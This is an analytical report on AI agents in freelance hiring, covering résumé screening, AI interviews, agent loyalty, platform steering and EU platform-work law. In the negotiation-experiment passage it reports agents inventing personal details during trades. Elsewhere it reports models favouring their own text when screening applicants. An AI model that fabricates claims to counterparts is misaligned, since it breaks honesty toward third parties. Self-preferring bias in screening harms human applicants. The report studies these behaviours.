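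Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to make everyone's work similar, so they see less reason to pay for experience. But the researchers had no data on job posts, and the jobs themselves may have changed. Freelancers interviewed for *From Producing to Validating* (2026) said clients increasingly produce routine work with AI, then hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. A client who needs a translation checked may care less about a degree than one who needs a whole book translated.

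Bangladeshi freelancers describe similar pressure in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). One said prices had kept falling as the work got easier. Only three participants spoke directly about falling prices, so the interviews help explain how prices might fall but don't show how common this is.

Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, by contrast, show no shift from reputation to price. Cutting a bid by a dollar improved a worker's chances by about the same amount before and after ChatGPT's release, while clients gave more weight to reputation afterward. The data end in mid-2024 and cover small coding jobs, and the study compares applicants for the same job instead of counting each worker's contracts over a quarter. A general shift from reputation to price is therefore plausible but not yet established.

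Workers may be paying for credentials that are losing value. In *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), several freelancers said they took formal courses mainly to get certificates that clients would recognize, even when AI tools could have taught them much the same things. If the Upwork results hold more widely, these certificates will help least in the fields where AI is most useful.

### When AI reads what AI wrote

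In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin says clients on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. That gives clients a strong reason to let an agent read the applications, but many models are biased toward text they generated themselves.

Xu, Li and Jiang tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Each model used the rest of a résumé to write a new version of the short summary at the top, then chose between its own version and the original. Both described the same person, so the choice depended only on the writing.

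After the researchers accounted for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models chose their own version 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human one. GPT-4o's gap was 82 points, which means it chose its own version about 91 percent of the time. The three models that the researchers checked against human judges preferred their own summaries even when the judges thought the human version was better.

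The researchers also simulated choosing four of ten résumés for a shortlist. Five were written by people, and five had summaries written by the model doing the screening. The candidates were equally qualified, but those with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. At 60 percent, they would take about 2.5 of the four places on average.

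Using AI at all matters more than using the same model as the client. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over other models', but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A worker who writes without AI can therefore be at a disadvantage with both human clients and AI agents. Human clients no longer give much weight to a tailored proposal, and an AI agent may prefer a competitor's AI-written one. The obvious response is to use AI too, but this further reduces what clients can learn from proposals. Since Uma serves both clients and workers on Upwork, workers who write proposals with it could have an advantage over those who don't. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

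Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce self-preference. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text lowered it from 82 to 61 percent in GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 percent in LLaMA 3.3. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside the main one lowered it to between 23 and 30 percent for all three models tested. But small models may show little self-preference partly because they are poor judges of writing, so adding their votes won't necessarily lead to better choices of workers. A marketplace could avoid some of the bias by using software to extract facts such as skills, dates and prices into a standard form, then comparing workers on those facts.

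### Interviews in place of proposals

If written applications reveal less, clients can interview workers instead. AI makes interviews cheap, and the best evidence that this can work comes from ordinary employment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a test of language and analytical skills, and made all the hiring decisions.

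Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73 percent got a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. That is 12 percent more offers, or about ten more per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. Much of these increases came from the additional offers. Among people who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to stay at least a month. In the newest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

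The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters but covered more of the topics on average. Applicants' answers to the AI also had more of the features that predicted an offer in human interviews. This suggests that the AI collected better information. However, when the AI had interviewed someone, recruiters put less weight on the interview and more on the language test.

Most applicants didn't seem to mind being interviewed by AI. Given a choice, 78 percent picked it, and those applicants had lower test scores on average. In the AI group, 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those who spoke to a person. However, 5 percent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the interviews had technical problems. Workers who dislike AI may also never apply. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment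 with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching.

### Do the results apply to freelance jobs?

The recruitment company could make an offer to everyone who met its standard, but the groomer needs only one designer, so better interviews can change who gets the job but not how many people are hired. A conversation is also a good test for customer service, where workers talk to people all day, but a poor one for web design, because a shy designer could interview badly and still build an excellent site.

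Human review may not carry over either. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. A groomer with 40 recordings to review will probably look only at the AI's scores, and the experiment didn't test whether those can replace a recruiter's judgment. Whether a worker stays for a month is also a poor measure of success for a job that takes a weekend.

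Interviews run by agents would take up much more of freelancers' time than of clients'. Suppose an interview takes 15 minutes. A groomer hiring a designer might personally interview three applicants, which takes the groomer 45 minutes and the designers 45 minutes in total. If an agent interviews all 40 applicants, the designers spend 10 hours in total and the groomer spends a few minutes reading scores. If all 40 are equally likely to win such jobs, each designer will spend an average of 10 hours in interviews for every job they get. For a $200 job that takes 10 hours, this cuts their pay from $20 an hour to $10, before fees and Connects.

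When clients conducted interviews themselves, an invitation was also a sign that they were serious, because interviewing took their time. AI interviews remove that sign, much as AI drafting removed the similar sign that long job posts gave. A platform could restore it by limiting interviews to the shortlist or by making clients pay workers for them. At $3 an interview, the groomer would pay $120 to interview all 40 designers but only $15 to interview the best five.

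## Whose interests the agent should serve

An agent that interviews 40 designers for one job saves the groomer time by taking up the designers' time. Whether it should do that depends on whose interests it should consider besides the groomer's, if anyone's. Real-estate agents, who also mediate between two people with different interests, have long faced the same problem.

### Loyalty, brokerage and dual agency

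A loyal agent puts its principal's interests ahead of its own and everyone else's, within the job it agreed to do. When representing a seller, it tries to get a high price and doesn't tell buyers the lowest price the seller would accept. A broker brings two sides together for a fee. It may represent one side or help both complete a deal without representing either. In dual agency, one agent represents both sides of the same deal.

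Suppose a seller would accept $480,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $520,000. A dual agent, who represents both of them and knows both figures, can't advise either on price without hurting the other. Dual agents usually keep both limits secret and stay out of the bargaining, so each side gets less help than a separate agent would give. Some American states ban dual agency, and others allow it if both sides consent.

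The agent's pay creates another conflict. An agent on a 3 percent commission earns $300 from an extra $10,000 on the price. If getting the higher price would take two more weeks of showing the house, the agent may prefer to sell now.

Upwork's Uma has both problems, since it works for both sides and Upwork takes a percentage. If the fee on a $500 website is 10 percent, paying the designer $50 more earns Upwork another $5, while a failed negotiation costs it the $50 fee. Upwork therefore has a much stronger interest in the two sides agreeing than in getting either of them a good price.

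### Does the agent owe workers anything?

One argument says that it doesn't:

1. The agent acts for the client.
2. Whoever acts for another person owes that person loyalty.
3. Loyalty means choosing whoever serves the client best.
4. Therefore, the agent owes workers nothing.

When the groomer asks ChatGPT or Claude to find a designer, it is reasonable to say that the assistant acts for the client. Uma, however, also works for the designer.

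The duty of loyalty is sound, because the groomer can't safely tell an agent their budget and deadline if it might use that information for someone else's benefit. But loyalty has limits that the client can't remove. A seller's agent may not turn buyers away because of their race, even if the seller wants it to. Loyalty also doesn't justify dishonesty, so the groomer's agent can refuse to tell a designer the budget, but it shouldn't invent a cheaper rival bid to push the price down.

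"Whoever serves the client best" also may not identify a single worker. When two designers are as closely matched as Ana and Ben, an agent that picks between them at random is as loyal to the groomer as one that always picks Ana.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if someone who owes loyalty to one person owes nothing to anybody else. Few people would accept this about lawyers, who fight for their clients but may not lie to the other side. The premises support a narrower conclusion, that the agent doesn't owe a designer the job, advice on what to charge, or as much effort as it gives the groomer. It can still owe designers honesty and some consideration for their time. For example, if five interviews would serve the groomer nearly as well as 40, an agent that holds all 40 gives no weight to the designers' time.

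Another reply to the argument is that an agent's biases can affect far more people than a human recruiter's. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps affects a few dozen people, while an agent with the same bias can shut a designer out of much of the market, a problem known as monoculture. Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients at the end of June. An agent that serves many clients also cannot simply be loyal to each of them, because when more of them want Ana than she has time for, no single client's instructions can determine who hires her.

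A defender of loyalty can answer that no groomer should have to make up for harm caused by thousands of other people's hires. That is persuasive about any one hire, but the company that supplies the agent sets one rule for all of them, so the argument doesn't excuse the company. It can add a lottery for near-ties, and each client would lose very little. The company therefore has duties because of its scale, but these don't entitle the agent to overrule the groomer in secret.

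### What AI developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from other people it deals with. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but shouldn't represent that party's interests. Claude also shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

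The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec mostly concern whose instructions take priority among OpenAI, developers and users. They protect outsiders mainly by limiting what those three can ask the model to do. For example, the model shouldn't break the law or treat people differently because of traits such as race or national origin when these aren't relevant. The honesty rules mostly cover what the model tells users and developers, so they give less guidance on what an agent may tell a designer during a negotiation.

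Both companies therefore make loyalty the default and set limits on it. Neither document entitles workers to a share of the work, so an agent could follow either one and still always send jobs to the same few people.

The rules are also unclear about interviews. Anthropic's constitution says that companies building on Claude can restrict what it does but can't turn it against its users' basic interests. A designer answering an AI interviewer's questions is talking to the model like a user, but the model is judging them for someone else. If the designer asks whether an answer hurt their chances, it matters whether they count as a user or as the other party.

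### Representative, broker or steward

Those who think the agent should loyally represent the client can argue that people can only delegate decisions to an agent whose aims they can predict. If the groomer's agent secretly passed over the best designer to help a newcomer, the groomer would get a worse designer because of a social policy they never chose. On this view, workers should get protection from their own agents and from laws and platform rules that bind every client equally. Courts work similarly, with a lawyer for each side and procedures that apply to both. In hiring, this arrangement is fair only if workers' agents are about as good as clients'.

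A neutral broker would instead look for a deal that suits both sides. Their interests often overlap in hiring, and both lose when a job post leaves out half the work. A broker that knows the groomer's budget is too low, or that the designer is busy until March, can stop them from wasting a week on each other. Sharing an agent also means that a designer who can't afford a good one doesn't have to bargain against one. But the broker has to keep each side's secrets and can't advise either on price. It also leaves existing inequality in place, since it would count a deal as a success even if the designer accepted a bad offer because rent was due.

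The case for a steward of the whole market starts with problems that aren't visible in any single deal, such as newcomers who can't get a first review and clients who all wait for the same busy designer. A representative has no reason to fix these problems, and a broker handling one deal at a time can't. A steward could give newcomers some exposure and spread clients among good designers, and most clients could do better over several hires even if one turned out slightly worse. But a steward's authority is weak because clients and workers haven't chosen one. The company best placed to act as steward is the platform, which could describe whatever earns it the most as good for the market.

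The choice should depend on who supplies the agent. An assistant that the groomer brings from outside should be a loyal representative, within the limits of honesty and law, because the groomer believes it is one. Uma can't loyally represent both sides, so it should act as a broker in each deal. The platform should set its general rules for rankings and invitations as a steward of the whole market, since they affect everyone's exposure. Upwork could make that acceptable by publishing the rules. A groomer who knows that one of five shortlist places goes to a newcomer can take this into account.

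### What the platform gains by steering

Steering means directing clients toward some workers rather than others. *Steering in online markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2020) describes several reasons platforms have to do it. They may take a larger cut from some workers or spend less on customer service for them. A bad experience can also discourage a client from hiring anyone else on the site, so a platform that wants repeat business has a reason to recommend good workers.

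Two other experiments tested paid promotion on large online labor markets. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studied workers' bids for the top places on a client's list. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) studied ads for workers who paid for premium membership.

| Experiment | Whom the platform promoted | Effect on who got hired | Effect on total hiring |
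|---|---|---|---|
| Barach and colleagues | Workers with a high score from the platform | Strong shift toward promoted workers | No detectable change |
| Filippas and colleagues | The highest bidders for each job | Promotion raised a worker's chance by 41% | No detectable change |
| Haanwinckel and colleagues | Premium members | Fewer hires of basic members | Fell by 0.9% |

Barach and colleagues worked with a platform that scored each applicant on their asking wage, star ratings and hours worked. The platform offered some clients a money-back guarantee on applicants who scored above 0.5. These applicants already had more than twice as many past jobs as the others and asked for about 50 percent more pay. The guarantee moved clients toward them, and there was some evidence that it hurt applicants below the cut-off. It didn't lead to more hires or detectably better matches.

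The researchers then replaced the guarantee with a plain recommendation, which steered clients just as well. Clients seem to have taken the guarantee as a sign of quality rather than followed it because it protected their money. A platform therefore has little commercial reason to risk its own money on its advice. The result also suggests that clients would trust an AI agent's shortlist even if the platform lost nothing when the shortlist was bad.

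In the bidding experiment, run in September and October 2021 with 106,788 employers, workers could bid for one of three top places. For some employers the bids had no effect, which let Filippas and colleagues separate the effect of promotion from differences between the workers. Workers who bid were about twice as likely to get hired even when their bid changed nothing, so they were probably better suited to those jobs. About 80 percent of the gain from promotion came from the higher place and the rest from a "Highly Interested" label. Applications without a winning bid led to a hire about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent when bids had no effect.

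Clients in that experiment weren't measurably worse off, since their ratings and spending after hiring didn't change. This may be partly because clients still interviewed candidates. Promotion got workers more interviews but didn't improve their chances of being hired after an interview, so a weak designer had little to gain by paying for it. One of the researchers worked for the marketplace and used a pen name to keep the marketplace anonymous.

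The 2019 premium-membership experiment, with 465,000 employers, had a worse result. Clients who saw the ads hired fewer basic members and didn't hire enough extra premium members to make up for it. The difference may be that clients can infer from a bid that the worker expects to suit that particular job, but can't infer this from a monthly membership. Using an economic model, Haanwinckel and colleagues estimate that banning premium tiers would raise welfare, measured as output minus search costs, by 4.2 percent. In the same model, stronger competition between platforms makes outcomes worse while premium memberships are legal, because platforms replace lost fees by selling more priority. Of the 20 platforms that Haanwinckel and colleagues list, ten sold premium memberships to workers in May 2025.

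*Monetizing Steering*, by Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, shows in theory that customers might do better either when a platform sells places or when its algorithm assigns them, depending on the market. An algorithm can also favor whoever earns the platform the most, without a label to disclose it.

### Paid places on Upwork

Upwork auctions the top places in a client's list of proposals. Workers can add a bid to a proposal, paid in Connects, which cost $0.15 each according to Upwork's *Win work with ads*. Only workers who match the job well enough can bid, and the four highest bidders get the top places. They pay what they bid if they still hold a top place when the auction closes, after seven days or at the first hire. They also pay if the client opens, shortlists or declines their proposal while it is in a top place.

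In Upwork's example, the four winners bid 35, 30, 25 and 20 Connects, a total of $16.50. A 10 percent fee on a $200 job would bring Upwork $20. On small jobs, Upwork could therefore earn almost as much from bids for the client's attention as from its fee on the contract.

Upwork's *Boosted Proposals* says clients can identify proposals with paid placement by a lightning bolt and a "Boosted" tag, but can't turn the feature off. Workers can also pay to raise their profiles in search results and recommendations. Upwork applies profile boosting automatically to every job post except Enterprise jobs, and warns clients that a boosted profile may not be the best fit. It also runs some posts as placebo jobs, where boosts are free and have no effect, so it has the data to measure whether boosting helps workers. Publishing the results would help designers decide whether to pay.

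These labels give a human client fair notice, but an AI agent might not pass them on. Suppose the groomer's assistant reads a list with four boosted designers at the top and recommends three of them without mentioning the tags. The groomer could then mistake paid placement for a recommendation on merit. A loyal assistant should shuffle the list before judging it and tell the groomer who has paid. Upwork tells clients how to request and review Uma's shortlists but doesn't say whether a boost affects who is included.

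Agents could also change what workers pay for. Upwork charges for a boost once the client opens the proposal, because this shows that the boost got some attention. If an agent opened all 40 proposals within a second and Upwork counted that as the client opening them, every designer who had boosted a proposal would pay, even if no human had looked at it.

### When one side has a better agent

The view that clients and workers should each have a loyal agent depends on those agents being well matched. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when they aren't. In December 2025, 69 of its employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent then negotiated in a Slack channel with a $100 budget, without consulting its user.

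The company ran four versions of the market at once. In the version with real deals, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later exchanged the goods. Another version also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The deals in those two versions were simulated, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

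In the mixed versions, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed version and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 for the same bike when Haiku was. Across all four versions, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was $20.05, so switching from a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer to an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer would raise the price by about a quarter of that average. Anthropic notes that the figures could be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

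People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but with so few people it is also compatible with a fairly strong preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence. Someone who sells a bike for $38 may find the price reasonable because they don't know that another agent would have got $65.

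Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. The agents also invented personal details. One agent, while arranging a day out with a dog, claimed to be busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the role of a human trader. This lie was harmless, but the same habit could lead an agent to invent a rival job offer, which would break Anthropic's own rules on honesty.

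A stronger model may not always get the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But which company made a model predicted who got the better deal more reliably than how strong the model was. Alibaba's strongest model kept 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. So a designer can't tell from a general ranking of models which one will bargain best for them.

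Liang and Xu also found that instructions about patience mattered more than anything else they varied, accounting for 90 percent of the explained differences in how the two sides divided the gains. A standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why patience matters. Two people take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to them with each round of delay. If both value a deal in the next round at 95 percent of a deal now, whoever makes the first offer gets 51 percent of the gains. If the designer values it at only 80 percent, because rent is due, a client who makes the first offer gets 83 percent.

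An agent could bargain as if its user had plenty of time, which would help workers who need money quickly. In Liang and Xu's experiment, however, each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be, whereas a real client's agent might not believe that the worker can wait.

Some of this probably applies to pay. Freelancers also agree on prices through messages, and both they and their clients can now connect their own agents to Upwork. A large firm can afford a better agent than a new designer can, and the designer won't know what rate a better agent would have negotiated. The platform could remove one source of inequality by giving both sides the same model, though they would still differ in how long they can wait for a deal.

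The dollar figures don't carry over to wages. Opus's advantage as a seller was about 13 percent of the average price, which would be $67 on a $500 website, but the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage grows with the price. Unlike an unsold bike, a designer's unused hours can't be sold later. An underpaid designer may also put less effort into the job, whereas a bike's quality is fixed before the sale. The traders were coworkers who had volunteered and were spending money Anthropic gave them. Real clients and workers have more at stake, which could make the advantage larger or lead people to check what their agents agree to.

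### A client who asks for workers who "sound American"

Suppose the groomer tells the agent to find a designer who "sounds American". A loyal agent should first find out what the groomer needs. If the designer will join weekly calls, the groomer may need someone who speaks English clearly, and the agent can test every applicant for that. A Kenyan designer who speaks clearly would pass. If the groomer just doesn't want a foreigner, loyalty doesn't require the agent to help, because the request is unfair and may be illegal. The agent should tell the groomer that it won't apply the filter, since pretending to apply it would be dishonest.

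A broker would also refuse, and would state the real requirement in the job post so designers could respond to it. A representative might prefer to say nothing to the designers because the request embarrasses the client.

A steward would look beyond this job. If 30 percent of clients ask for clear English on calls and the agent's test wrongly fails designers with Kenyan accents, those designers lose access to almost a third of the work, even though every client had a legitimate reason for asking. A steward would therefore check the test's results by accent, which only the platform has enough data to do, and stop using the test for jobs that don't involve calls.

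A voice job may genuinely require an American accent, for example if the character is from Texas. Under all three views, the agent should then judge the actor's recording and ignore the actor's nationality.

### A better worker who pays a lower fee

Upwork charges workers a fee of 0 to 15 percent and says only that it sets the fee based on factors that support "a balanced and competitive environment across different types of work". Suppose Nora and Omar both offer to build a $1,000 website. Nora would satisfy 85 percent of clients like the groomer and pays a 5 percent fee. Omar would satisfy 80 percent and pays 15 percent. Upwork would earn $50 from Nora's contract and $150 from Omar's.

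Repeat business gives Upwork a reason to recommend Nora anyway. If satisfied clients come back and unsatisfied ones leave, recommending Omar gains Upwork $100 now but loses it 5 percent of the client's future value. Recommending Nora is therefore more profitable only if a returning client is worth more than $2,000 to Upwork. Upwork reported $5,230 of spending per active client in mid-2026 and keeps about a fifth of what clients spend, so an average client brings in roughly $1,000 a year. At that rate, Upwork would profit from recommending Nora to a client who would stay for three years, but not to a groomer who buys one website. Upwork's self-interest therefore protects regular clients much better than occasional ones. There is no public evidence that Upwork steers clients based on fees.

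A loyal representative would choose Nora. So would a broker, because Omar's higher fee doesn't make him a better match. A steward might give Omar a turn if he were new or nearly as good, but not because he pays more. Since all three views rule out using the fee, a platform has no good defense for using it secretly. The platform could prevent the problem by charging every applicant for the same job the same percentage, or by keeping fee data away from the software that ranks people. An auditor could change only the fees in a test copy of the system and check whether the ranking changes.

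### A worker's lowest acceptable rate

An agent bargaining for a designer has to know when to reject an offer. Suppose Carla tells her agent she would work for $30 an hour, and the groomer's agent knows the groomer would pay $50. Any rate between $30 and $50 would leave both Carla and the groomer better off.

If each side has a loyal representative, Carla's agent asks for more than $30 and keeps that figure secret. The groomer's agent may try to infer it, for example from what Carla charged before. *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?* (Barach and Horton, 2020) reports a field experiment that hid applicants' past pay from employers. Workers who bargained with those employers got better deals, so hiding past rates would help Carla. She might also give her agent a minimum slightly above her real one, since Anthropic warns that other people may trick agents into revealing information.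 But if she sets it too high, she could lose a job she wanted.

A broker that knows both limits could split the difference and propose $40. This rewards lying, even though it sounds fair. If Carla claims that her minimum is $38, the broker proposes $44. If another client could pay only $36, the same lie would prevent a deal that both wanted. The broker would do better to keep both limits secret, tell the two sides only whether a deal is possible, and let them make their own offers.

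A steward's stronger objection to splitting the difference would be that it pays workers less for having worse alternatives. Suppose two equally good designers apply to a client who would pay $50. One lives in Manila and would accept $10, and the other lives in Chicago and would accept $40. Splitting the difference gives them $30 and $45 for the same work. If a platform's agent learned everyone's minimum, it could do this across the whole market without anyone seeing the pattern. A steward would therefore base suggested rates on the job, not on workers' minimums. It would also need to let the Manila designer offer a lower price, because that may be the only way to compete with someone who has more reviews.

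## What the law requires, and how a worker can contest a decision

Laws on hiring mostly deal with single decisions, such as rejecting an application or closing an account. On a marketplace, a worker can lose most of their income without any such decision. Suppose Pia, a web designer in Milan, gets 12 invitations from clients one month, seven the next and three the month after. Her account is open, her reviews are good, and nobody has told her that anything has changed.

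Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a worker's calendar may be empty because clients want something different, demand has fallen, the worker has changed their profile, or the platform has intervened. A regulator would treat each of these causes differently, but the worker sees the same empty calendar in every case.

Wang also cites a 2026 survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which 43 percent of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries faced a mix of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. The sample wasn't random, so the figure may not hold for platform workers in general. The survey also doesn't show how ranking changes affect income.

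### What an EU platform must tell Pia

The main EU law on this is *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, so Pia would rely on the Italian law that implements it. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It therefore protects Pia on an American marketplace, but not a designer in Nairobi who works for a client in Paris.

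The directive doesn't cover sites that only list or display workers, because a platform must play a significant role in matching to qualify. Upwork ranks workers, invites them and handles their pay, so it probably qualifies.

The directive is best known for presuming that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. Pia sets her own rates and chooses her jobs, so she would probably remain self-employed. But most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people too.

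Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers in writing which kinds of decision its automated systems make or support, the main factors they consider, and how much each factor counts. Pia can ask for this information at any time. The platform must also tell workers before it makes changes that affect how work is organized, so if a new ranking system caused the drop, it should have told Pia beforehand. Article 9 also lets her move her ratings and reviews to another platform free of charge, which could spare an experienced worker from starting again without a record.

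These duties are easier to meet with a formula than with a language model. If on-time delivery makes up 30 percent of a score, the platform can say so. For a model that reads whole profiles, the platform would have to estimate each detail's weight by changing one detail at a time and recording how the model's choices change.

Article 10, on human oversight, requires a platform to evaluate at least every two years how its automated decisions affect workers, including whether they treat workers equally. Pia can ask for the results. The people in charge of oversight must have the authority to override the software. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing or dropping the system.

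A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The directive's introductory notes, called recitals, count limiting someone's access to work as a restriction. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves. Pia could still use them to argue that software shouldn't have removed her from most searches on its own. The platform would reply that a lower ranking isn't a restriction, and a court would have to decide.

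Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person who can discuss it. If Pia asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The article refers only to a "decision", but a recital extends the right to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". This wording best supports Pia's request, since her problem is that she repeatedly did not receive invitations.

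An explanation doesn't entitle Pia to her old ranking. The platform has to correct a decision only if it violated her rights, for example through discrimination or misuse of her data. A lower ranking based on an accurate score and a lawful rule may not violate any of her rights. The platform must make any correction within two weeks of adopting the decision. That deadline is hard to apply to a decline with no starting date.

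Pia could claim compensation if the platform violated her rights. If a ranking error deprives her of six invitations a month, and one invitation in six leads to a $500 contract, she loses about $500 a month. That is serious for her but probably too little to pay for a lawsuit, so the directive allows workers' representatives to bring cases for several people at once. Regulators can also fine the platform up to the maximum in EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Based on its third-quarter revenue, 4 percent of Upwork's annual revenue would be about $30 million.

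### Workers who count as business users

Article 11 doesn't apply to workers who are also "business users" under the 2019 Platform to Business Regulation. Roughly, a business user is someone who sells to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. A consumer is a person buying for purposes outside their own business.

Pia's rights may therefore depend on who buys her websites. The dog groomer needs a website for a business, so the groomer isn't a consumer. If all Pia's clients are businesses, she probably keeps her rights under Article 11. Someone who assembles furniture for households on TaskRabbit probably counts as a business user and loses those rights. The directive doesn't explain how to treat the many freelancers who sell to both businesses and consumers.

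Business users instead get weaker rights under the 2019 regulation, which requires platforms to publish the main factors in their rankings and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also explain how payments can affect rankings, which would include boosts like Upwork's. All but small platforms must run a free complaint system and give each complainant an individual answer. But the regulation sets no two-week deadline, and the furniture assembler couldn't tell from the published factors why their ranking dropped in the past three months.

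Even these rights may not last. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) explains that a package meant to simplify EU digital law would repeal the regulation, although another major EU law relies on its definitions. A paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents member states' governments, lists the repeal among the Commission's proposals. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on October 21, but this doesn't change the law. Unless legislators keep or replace the complaint procedure, the furniture assembler could end up with no right to a review under either law.

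### Which countries met the deadline

EU member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to the Hungarian news site 444 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the directive.

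*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. It also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. In September, Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). The Czech Republic has a draft whose main provisions should take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

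Pia is lucky to live in Milan. In Berlin, she generally couldn't enforce the directive against a private company until Germany passed its own law. She could ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or try to claim damages from the German state. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take late countries to court. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive.

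### Data, discrimination and the AI Act

Even without the new directive, EU data protection law lets Pia ask for a copy of the personal data a platform holds about her, whether or not she is an employee. British drivers used a similar right to get the records for the audit of Uber's dynamic pricing. Pia's records might include her scores and the dates they changed, but not other workers' data, so she couldn't easily tell whether her ranking fell relative to theirs.

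The simplification package could also weaken this right, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament may resist. Its June draft report largely keeps the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

EU discrimination law also protects many self-employed people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company's freedom to choose its contractors did not allow it to refuse a self-employed video editor a new contract because of his sexual orientation. If a worker can show facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it didn't discriminate. These laws cover traits such as race, sex and age, but not nationality as such, which leaves a gap in protection for workers who are penalized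 because of their country.

The closest precedent for Pia's case is from 2020, when a court in Bologna ruled against the food delivery company Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. The riders kept their accounts but lost opportunities, much as Pia did. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in a case about drivers whom automated systems had removed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite both cases as victories for workers, but Uber's drivers at least had a clear decision to challenge.

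The EU's AI Act will add rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many used to recruit, evaluate or assign work to people, including the self-employed. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the employment rules to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

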